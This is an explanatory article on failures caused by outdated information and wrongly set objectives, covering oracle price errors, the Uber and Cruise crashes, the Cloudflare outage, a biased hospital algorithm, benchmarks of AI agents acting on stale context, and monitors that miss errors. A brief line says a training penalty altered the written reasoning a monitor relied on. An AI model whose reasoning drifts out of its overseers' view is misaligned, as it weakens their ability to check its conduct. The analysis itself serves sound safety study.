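Moonwell's price was wrong by 99.9%. Anyone who knew roughly what cbETH cost would have noticed the error immediately, and a rule rejecting sudden changes of more than, say, 20% would have blocked it. The same rule would have let Aave's error through, since the price of ETH often moves by 3% in a day. Aave's error was obvious only in the exchange rate, where a fall of 2.85% was about forty times the usual weekly change and in the wrong direction.

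People noticed both errors within minutes. Rekt reports that Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, reacted after four minutes, and LlamaRisk says it spotted the unusual liquidations at Aave about as quickly. But the liquidation programs had started in the same block as the faulty price. At Aave, the corrected price arrived after 4 hours and 8 minutes, long after the liquidations had ended.

A faster correction would have helped more at Moonwell. Anthias Labs cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing, which stopped people from borrowing it at the false price, but liquidations of existing loans continued. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could shorten them. Such a delay gives users time to examine a change before it takes effect. The faulty update had presumably gone through the same procedure, and nobody had used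 the time to check the price it would produce.

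## What do these errors look like outside trading?

Aave could refund its borrowers, but similar faults in an automated car can injure or kill someone within seconds. Two such crashes are unusually well documented because the cars recorded their software's estimate of the situation at each moment.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

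The system detected objects by radar, camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for vehicles.

Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the tracking history and started again. An object without a history had no known speed, so the system generally predicted that it would stay where it was. The woman's class changed many times as she crossed:

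| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
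| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but each time the system changed how it classified her, it had only one position to work from. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the system still assumed the wrong goal, because it treated vehicles and bicycles as travelling along the road, not across it.

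The system also assigned no goal of "crossing the road" to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it classified her as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified this woman as one. As at Knight Capital, the program lacked a record it needed, though here the record was of someone else's movements.

The lost seconds determined whether the car could stop in time. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and stopping from a speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph and needed about 29 metres to stop, and it had 74. When the system first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 27 metres but had roughly 22.

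Even then it did not brake. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so it programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the employee took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The braking rule was itself a wrongly set objective, because it took account of the harm from needless braking but gave no value to hitting somebody more slowly.

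Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. In the simulations, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

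The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of drivers. The software recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

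Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that the changes fix this fault, but weaker evidence that the software can handle situations Uber did not already know about.

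### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi, which had no passengers, ran over her and stopped. It then started again and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines. Counting from the moment the taxi touched the pedestrian, the main events were:

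- 2.9 seconds before: the other car hits her in the next lane.
- 0.78 seconds before: she lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it.
- 0.25 seconds before: the taxi starts to brake and steer.
- 0 seconds: the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a collision on the side.
- 1.78 seconds after: the taxi stops.
- 1.83 seconds after: it moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph.
- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good.

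The software located the collision using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before impact. At that point the lidar detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. Cruise's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but after a side collision, which the software had registered, they required the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane.

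The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it had met that requirement. But Cruise's stored map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position. The taxi moved because its information about both the impact and the lane was wrong. Correct information about either would probably have kept it where it was.

Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, but the car followed preset rules in responding to the collision. The error was in the pedestrian's recorded position. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It also found that the software's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not affect the pull-over, because the rules treated any small or unknown object as a person.

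Koopman argues that pulling over was an inadequate goal here, though it is sensible after a minor bump because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian, had probably hit her and could no longer locate her, so in his view it should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff. This argument is strong because waiting would have blocked a lane, whereas moving risked severe injury. Exponent partly agrees, saying that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have looked before driving on. The rule was therefore also missing a condition, since it let the car move while a person it might have hit was unaccounted for.

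The two analyses differ more on the first impact. Exponent calculates that the taxi could have avoided it only by ordering braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. Koopman correctly concludes that an immediate response would have been enough, but the taxi would have had to order braking the instant the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman's other criticism is stronger. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, and the taxi kept accelerating.

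The dragging ended when the pedestrian's body resisted the movement and one wheel spun. The mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the taxi into a fault mode that made it stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. One of its cameras showed her lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact. According to the company's interview notes, which Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one of them saw that it "was already pulling over to the side". This information did not reach the people handling the crisis, and an engineer had to work out from the data that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. He told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

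Later that day, Cruise was still telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise recalled the software in November. In a summary, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, described the defect as a collision detection system that could make a car pull over when it should stay still.

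### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: a bad file, delivered quickly

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites. A machine-learning model on its network scores each request to indicate whether a person or a bot (an automated program) sent it, and website owners can use the score to block bots. A "feature file" lists the traits the model considers. Since bots change tactics often, Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its machines around the world. This kept the model's information current, but it also meant that any error in the file could spread quickly to the whole network.

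Cloudflare (2025) traces the fault behind the outage to a hand-written database query that collected the traits from a table without specifying which database the table was in. This had never mattered, because the query had access to only one copy. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the access permissions, and the query started to return entries from the underlying copies as well.

The file normally listed about 60 traits, but duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit for the software on Cloudflare's machines. The software had no instructions for handling a larger file, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The first errors appeared at 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw a significant share of the services that depend on Cloudflare fail within minutes.

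Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack, for three reasons. First, the errors came and went, which is unusual for an internal fault but plausible for an attack. The errors were intermittent because engineers were updating the database cluster piece by piece, and the file was faulty only if the query ran on an updated part. Each good file brought the network back for five minutes. Second, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it ran on another company's systems. This was a coincidence, but it looked as if somebody was attacking both. Third, a botnet called Aisuru had recently carried out a series of very large attacks.

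An automated test detected the problem after three minutes, at 11:31. Staff first investigated a storage service that had slowed down, and they weren't confident that the feature file was responsible until 13:37. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had an older, correct one in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

For some customers, the same failure was harder to notice. Cloudflare was moving its traffic from an older version of its software to a newer one, and only the newer version crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which bot-blocking rules took to mean that the request came from a bot. Websites with such rules turned away real visitors, and Cloudflare's software gave no error that explained why. It had treated a missing score as an actual score of zero, much as a program reads the empty sales record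 as "nothing sold yet".

Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had finished a programme of repairs. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If its software cannot read a new feature file, it keeps using the last good one, a policy the company calls "fail stale". This deliberately accepts old information, which works well for a bot filter because a list of traits from an hour ago is probably still nearly right. For a share price, it would recreate the frozen feed. The policy also doesn't stop a readable file with wrong contents, which Cloudflare would have to detect from its effects during the staged release.

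### The hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A wrongly set objective can last for years if each result looks reasonable. Many US hospitals give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. The algorithms calculate risk scores from past data, and people have plenty of time to check the scores.

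One widely used algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. If the scores measured need equally well for both groups, then at any given score

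average illness of Black patients = average illness of white patients

The hospital's programme automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

The reason was unequal access to care. If two people are equally ill but one of them gets less treatment, that person costs less, and a model that predicts costs gives them a lower score. The averages for the whole sample show how large the gap in spending was:

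| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Yearly cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Cost divided by conditions | $4,443 | $6,283 |
| Average percentile of the score | 52 | 50 |

The third row is only a rough comparison, because conditions differ in severity and people without any also need care. It is consistent, though, with the number of visits, since Black patients went to the emergency department nearly twice as often and had fewer outpatient appointments.

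Simple checks would have been reassuring. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average, and they made up 18% of the programme but only 12% of the sample. Cost also looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. The proxy failed even though no patient was trying to raise a score, as often happens in cases of Goodhart's law. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as separate records of how ill people were, data that outside researchers rarely get.

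"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the algorithm predicts might not achieve the full increase. A model trained to predict the number of diagnosed conditions, for instance, would still miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

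The algorithm's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, and by that standard cost was the wrong target. These programmes are also meant to save money, and cost would have been the right target for a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients. The detailed evidence comes from a single hospital, but Obermeyer and colleagues consider the algorithm typical of its kind and cite industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

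### Speed, reversibility and who noticed

| Case | Time from error to harm | Could anyone undo the harm? | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact | No | The employee at the wheel, about a second before impact |
| Cruise | 1.8 seconds from the misread collision to the dragging | No | Remote staff, within about 5 seconds |
| Cloudflare | 23 minutes from the database change to the first errors | Mostly, by restoring an old file | An automated test, after 3 minutes |
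| Hospital algorithm | Months or years | Only for future patients | Outside researchers, years later |

In both car crashes, the harm came too fast for a remote reviewer to prevent it. The employee in Tempe could have prevented the collision, but only by watching the road herself, because the alarm left her less time than a person needs to press a button. A better alarm for Cruise's remote staff would not have helped much, since the taxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. In such cases, the protection has to be built into the system before it starts operating.

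Cloudflare had time to respond because its failure was reversible. Most visitors who got an error page could try again later, and the old file still worked. The hospital could also calculate new scores, but that would not give earlier patients the care they had missed.

How soon people noticed an error depended more on its symptoms than on the time available. Cloudflare's error pages set off a test within minutes, while the hospital had years to find its mistake but no error message to prompt a search. Medical records that the hospital kept for other purposes contained the evidence all along, just as the Cruise taxi's cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs.

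## Do current AI agents notice that their information is out of date?

A language model might notice that its information is outdated even if nobody programmed a check for it, because it can reason about how quickly prices, files or people's circumstances change. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI agents often failed to notice a change unless something alerted them to it. The strongest models responded well once alerted.

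### How an agent's context fills up

An agent's context grows as it works. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the context before step *t* as

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the prompt, each *a* is an action such as opening a file, and each *o* is the result that came back. If the agent opens a settings file at step 3, the text stays in the context, and the model reads it again before every later step, whatever has happened to the file since. In the paper's definition, a result from a source *R* is stale at step *j* if it is still in the context but differs from what the source would now return:

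*o*ᵢ is stale at step *j* if *o*ᵢ is in *C*ⱼ and *o*ᵢ ≠ readⱼ(*R*)

An agent's context contains only what the agent read earlier. To find out whether that information is still current, the agent has to read the source again, and nothing in the old text prompts it to. In one example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

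Many coding agents also load a file of project notes at the start of each session and search for further documents when a task needs them. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line program this way, with about 660 lines of rules loaded in every session and 34 documents available on request. Outdated documents were the main cause of failure, and at least twice they led the agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. One document described character statistics that had since moved to another part of the program, so the agent based its damage calculations on the abandoned part. The code looked correct, and the fault appeared only in testing. This evidence comes from one developer's experience with one project.

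Some systems instead rebuild most of the context for every decision. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptocurrency trading agents whose prompts contained market data, current holdings, recent actions, memory notes and the time. Even then, the model may not use the information it is given. In tests before launch, the developers moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

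### When a file changes after the agent has read it

Liu and colleagues tested three models on 40 questions that required facts from several documents. Before each run, the test software replaced at least one true sentence with a false but plausible one, such as one with a different year. Once the agent had read the false sentence, the software restored the true one without telling the agent. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored documents.

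The study compared this untreated condition with three remedies:

- An alert added a line to the next tool result stating that the file had changed.
- A forced comparison blocked the answer until the agent had looked at the old and new text side by side.
- An automatic repair system called Concord recorded which file each result came from. When a file changed, Concord corrected small differences directly in the agent's context. For larger changes, it removed the old text and required the agent to read the file again.

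| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Forced comparison | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Automatic repair | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| Files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and they largely determine the cost.)

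All three models answered every question correctly when the files stayed the same, so the changes caused the errors in the other rows. Without a remedy, the models still got 59 of 120 answers right. They may have known some of these answers from training, since the restored sentences were ordinary facts from Wikipedia. So they may have noticed the changes even less often than the first row suggests.

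The agents also had little chance to notice that their information was out of date. In 28 of GLM 5.2's 40 untreated runs, the software restored the remaining sentences only when the agent tried to answer. A person who had read the same file a minute earlier would probably have given the same wrong answer.

The alert is a better test of the model because it gives it a reason to check. After the alert, GLM 5.2 reread a file in 18 runs and answered correctly in 17 of them. It did not reread in the other 22 runs and answered correctly in only 6. The model could use the new text, but it often did not reread the file to get it.

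The forced comparison recovered most of the answers but used about 60% more tokens than the alert. Automatic repair used 46% fewer tokens than the forced comparison and slightly fewer than using no remedy.

Concord's perfect score warrants some caution because Liu and colleagues tested their own system on a small set of tasks, with changes they had chosen to mislead the agent. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, so it would miss a change that a colleague made in another program. It also leaves unchanged any summary or plan that the agent has already made from the old text. An agent that condenses long conversations, as Lobstar Wilde's software did, could therefore keep an outdated fact in a summary that Concord does not track.

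### When memory contains both versions

An agent with long-term memory often stores both an old fact and its replacement. Retrieval software usually shows the model the stored texts most similar to the question. It finds them by converting the question and each text into lists of numbers and picking the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) shows why similarity does not reveal which version of a fact is current. A note giving a session timeout of 1,800 seconds and a later note giving 3,600 differ only in the number, so both match a question about the timeout almost equally well. Yadav also measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs that contradicted each other scored 0.81 on average, and pairs that restated the same fact scored 0.80. Software that uses only similarity therefore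 cannot tell an update from a repetition.

Yadav then asked a small model 90 questions about software facts that had changed, such as function names and settings. With ordinary retrieval, the model gave the outdated value in 5% to 30% of cases, depending on the type of fact, and it often declined to answer. When it had to answer, this rose to between 15% and 40%. The rate was lowest for version numbers, where the higher number is usually the newer one.

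The notes carried no dates, and a model that guessed between two undated values would be wrong half the time, so these errors reflect missing information more than poor reasoning. Yadav's own product, MemStrata, retires a fact when a newer one gives a different value for the same property, and it cut the error rate to between 0% and 3%. But the software first has to identify the property and the value. It did so for about 97% of the simple sentences in the tests but only about 44% in a messier set, which Yadav left out of the results because the set had flaws.

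Labelling the order of facts may not be enough to keep small models from using outdated ones. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, numbered the facts and told two models that higher numbers replace lower ones. Given the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers swapped one unrelated fact for the obsolete version, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 questions correctly and the larger Qwen3-14B answered 65. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

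Age may not be the only reason. The new facts were invented, and many of them, such as a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, contradicted common knowledge. The models may have defaulted to the facts that were familiar from training. Their training therefore worked against the right answer here, whereas it supported the right answer in the Concord tests.

Larger models struggle when nobody states that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, handled 55% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 16%.

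The wording of the question made a large difference. For changes to the same fact, such as a move to another city, Gemini recognised the old fact as outdated 92% of the time when asked about it directly, but corrected it only 30% of the time when the question was based on the old fact. For indirect changes like the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. An agent can therefore pass a direct test of whether it knows a fact has changed and still act on the old version when a user's request is based on it. Newer models may do better, since the ones tested date from early 2026 or before.

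### Judging how much time has passed

A person who looked up a share price an hour ago knows to check it again. An AI agent can do the same only if it can estimate how much time has passed and how quickly the information tends to change.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user returned to it after a short, medium or long gap. Human reviewers judged whether the agent should check again or answer from the earlier result. The researchers kept 3,016 cases with a clear verdict and scored each model as follows:

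score = ½ × (share of needed checks that the model made + share of unneeded checks that it skipped)

A model would score 50% by guessing, always checking, or never checking. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the models had no information about how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models checked more often with timestamps, whether or not a check was needed.

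The models also checked more often in longer conversations. This suggests that they used the number of messages as a proxy for elapsed time, which fails when a user sends two messages a day apart. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped the OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini, and additional training greatly improved the small models that received it.

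Those models are now old, but recent agents still make mistakes with time. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated smart home on tasks such as running a device for a set period or cancelling a scheduled action that had become unsafe. Claude Code with Opus 5 met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with each of two models, Astra and Sol. Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the agents, and the tasks involve planning as well as noticing old information. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, also points out that access to timestamps is not enough.

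### When the news comes after the decision

If a fact changes after a well-timed check, only later news can correct the decision, because of the freshness ceiling. Merimi and colleagues tested how well models use such news in invented scenarios about plans involving restaurants, trains and the like.

One set contained 75 decisions and many misleading news items. Later news made 48 of the decisions wrong. A model that never received the news kept all its original choices, so it was right in 27 of 75 cases, or 36%.

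In the other conditions, software matched each news item to the decisions it might affect. Before the deadline for changing a decision, the software called the model again, showed it the matched items and asked whether to keep the choice. If the model switches only when it has received the decisive item, then

accuracy = (share that should stand × keep rate) + (share that should change × delivery rate × switch rate)

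A simple method that delivered only news items naming the chosen option caught 56% of the decisive ones. With this method, a model with perfect judgement would score 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56, or 72%. The three models scored 72% to 73%, so nearly all their errors came from news that never reached them.

A word search based on the full text of each decision returned every decisive item. Accuracy rose to 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 85% for Qwen3-235B.

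These results look far better than those for the alert in the Concord study, probably because the software reopened the decision and gave the model the news, so the model did not have to suspect a change or fetch anything. In a second set of 128 decisions, models switched in 91% to 100% of the cases where decisive news arrived. These rates overstate the weaker models' judgement, because with search-based delivery those models also switched in 20% to 67% of the cases where the decisive item had not arrived, in response to other news.

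Weaker models mainly misjudged when a change took effect. The second set included 16 decisions where a disruption ended before the planned activity and 16 where it began afterwards, so all 32 original choices were still right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of them, Qwen3-235B kept 5 and the small model Ministral 8B kept none. The two weaker models responded to the announcement of a disruption without checking whether it overlapped with the plan. A rule that removed news about disruptions starting after the activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the first set from 85% to 92%, though a difference this small could be chance.

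News is harder to deliver when it doesn't mention the plan it affects. For example, a notice about a power cut may name only a substation, while the decision names only a restaurant. The word search delivered 2 of 16 such notices. When a model had listed in advance what could spoil each plan, including the substation, the software delivered 92% of all decisive notices in the set. Real news is longer and messier than these invented notices, so the percentages may be different for real news.

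### Trading agents in live markets

Live markets constantly supply fresh prices, but an agent can still trade on old instructions. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two groups of agents on their own company's platforms. The first group, 3,505 agents, traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second, more than 500 agents, traded at live prices from June to August, mostly with simulated money.

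One agent in the second group opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that was no longer in its settings, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. The old text was presumably still in the agent's memory. Its price data may have been current, but it was pursuing an outdated objective. Agents that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, but the link was weak, and agents that were losing money may have had more to write about.

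The second group did poorly overall. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents also failed to adjust to current conditions, typically trading with five times their stake in both calm and turbulent markets. Losses forced the closure of 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases, and 3% to 5% in most of the others. Most of these positions were simulated, and the simulation closed them later than the real exchange would have. Agents that first calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure still took positions of the same size. Users chose a risk setting that largely determined these sizes, so the model was only partly responsible.

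A better model might not have helped much. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations, three leading models made decisions of nearly equal quality. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test across several markets, also found that the software around the model affected results more than the model did. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that good scores on standard tests do not lead to good trading.

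Other live tests come closer to the question of outdated information. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Trader*, gave six models very little information and left them to find current news themselves. They conclude that risk control determined how well an agent coped across markets. *LiveMACE* (2026) scored five models on their use of memory during a month of simulated trading at live prices. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.86 for Grok 4.20.

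Researchers cannot tell from profits and losses how often old information caused a bad trade, because luck affects the results too much. Barton and colleagues ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other gained $21.

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, shoppers could not check out for about six hours. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which incident this was or what the advice was.

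Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI. It says that an engineering team made an error, that the company's systems let the error spread further than they should have, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Roytburg reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that somebody removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon disputes much of the press coverage and says the Financial Times has corrected some of its claims.

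Amazon is right that better limits would have reduced the damage wherever the advice came from. An engineer who read the wiki directly could have made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and an experienced engineer may know which pages nobody maintains. A tool that draws advice from such a page can omit these clues, so the engineer sees a confident answer with no sign of its age. Amazon has not said whether the tool showed its source or the date of the page, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tool contributed to the error.

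## Why do people and monitoring systems miss these errors?

Knight Capital had a monitoring tool, Moonwell had human and AI reviewers, and the hospital had detailed medical records, yet nobody caught those errors in time. Errors from old data or a wrong objective are hard to see because the output looks the same as usual, the system's stated confidence doesn't change, and proof of the mistake arrives late. The monitor may also have the same outdated data or wrong objective, and people may miss a real warning among hundreds of others.

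### Valid form, wrong content

Most automatic checks test the form of a value, for instance whether a price is above zero or a file has the expected layout. A wrong value often has the right form, and so does whatever the system calculates from it.

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe a fault in which live database queries wrongly returned zero for some of the model's inputs. The model still produced a whole number from 1 to 20, usually the correct score or close to it. Zero was also a plausible input, because many families have no record with a given service. Checking that values were within the permitted range would therefore not have revealed the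 fault, but comparing them with values recalculated later did.

Automatic correction can hide a fault even from someone who is looking at the right display. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, notes that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. A heating system with a leak, for example, may pump harder and keep the temperature normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

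### Confidence that ignores the age of the data

A model usually calculates its confidence from its input values. The same values therefore give the same confidence whether they are a second or a month old, unless their age is also an input.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with current data and always wrong once the underlying fact has changed. If the fact changes λ times a second on average, then

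stated confidence = 0.95

actual accuracy = 0.95 × e^(−λ × age)

For a fact that changes every 10 seconds on average, accuracy is 78% with 2-second-old data and 35% with 10-second-old data. The model's confidence is 95% in both cases, so an operator who reviews only low-confidence decisions would see no more cases when the data is older.

Repeatedly retraining a model can also hide outdated data. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, explains that when a data table stops updating, the model adjusts, and its results stay reasonably good while slowly getting worse. Google's app store, Play, once refreshed a table that nobody had updated for six months, and the app install rate rose by 2% with no other change. Zinkevich writes that such a refresh sometimes improves results more than any other launch that quarter.

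Retraining presumably teaches the model to rely less on the outdated table, so its confidence may become accurate again. A fresh table would still have given better results, but no chart of past performance shows that. Zinkevich recommends tracking statistics of the data, such as the share of examples in which a value is present. A drop in that share from 90% to 60% is a sign of trouble even if the predictions still look fine.

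### Outcomes that arrive late

Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal many of these errors, but often only after a long wait. The Allegheny model predicts events in the months after a call, such as whether a child will have to leave home. If staff investigate the call, a social worker's visit gives an earlier indication, but otherwise the county may learn of a mistake only if somebody calls again.

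A delay in learning outcomes matters more at high speed. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and each outcome is known only after a day, it makes 86.4 million decisions before anyone can evaluate the first. Operators therefore watch proxies that are available sooner, such as clicks or installs.

### Monitors that share the fault

The chapter *Slow Growth and Optimization and Complex models* in Google's guide describes an engineer who improves a model that predicts app installs. The prediction error falls, and a live experiment shows more installs. At the launch meeting, someone points out that daily active users have dropped by 5%, and the team decides not to launch. A monitor that tracked only installs would have shown a success, because it measured the same thing as the objective. Likewise, the penalty in the Gemini training error changed the written reasoning that a monitor would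 have relied on.

A monitor can also depend on a component that has failed. This happened at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2021, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK. In January 2021 the company had switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug meant that this also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders and its price and volume checks.

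Four months later the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. The company's risk staff relied on notifications from the control, which sent none because it was off. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Citigroup's technicians stopped the router at 14:45, after it had generated 1,066,493 orders.

Bainbridge had asked in 1983 who would notice when an alarm system was not working, and suggested that some processes need "alarms on alarms".

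### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A year later the same company had a much more expensive accident. The notices from the PRA and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describe fixed rules and thresholds throughout and mention no learned model.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order-entry system had one field for the value of the sale and another for the quantity, counted in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total. That was roughly 7,600 times the intended amount, according to Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*.

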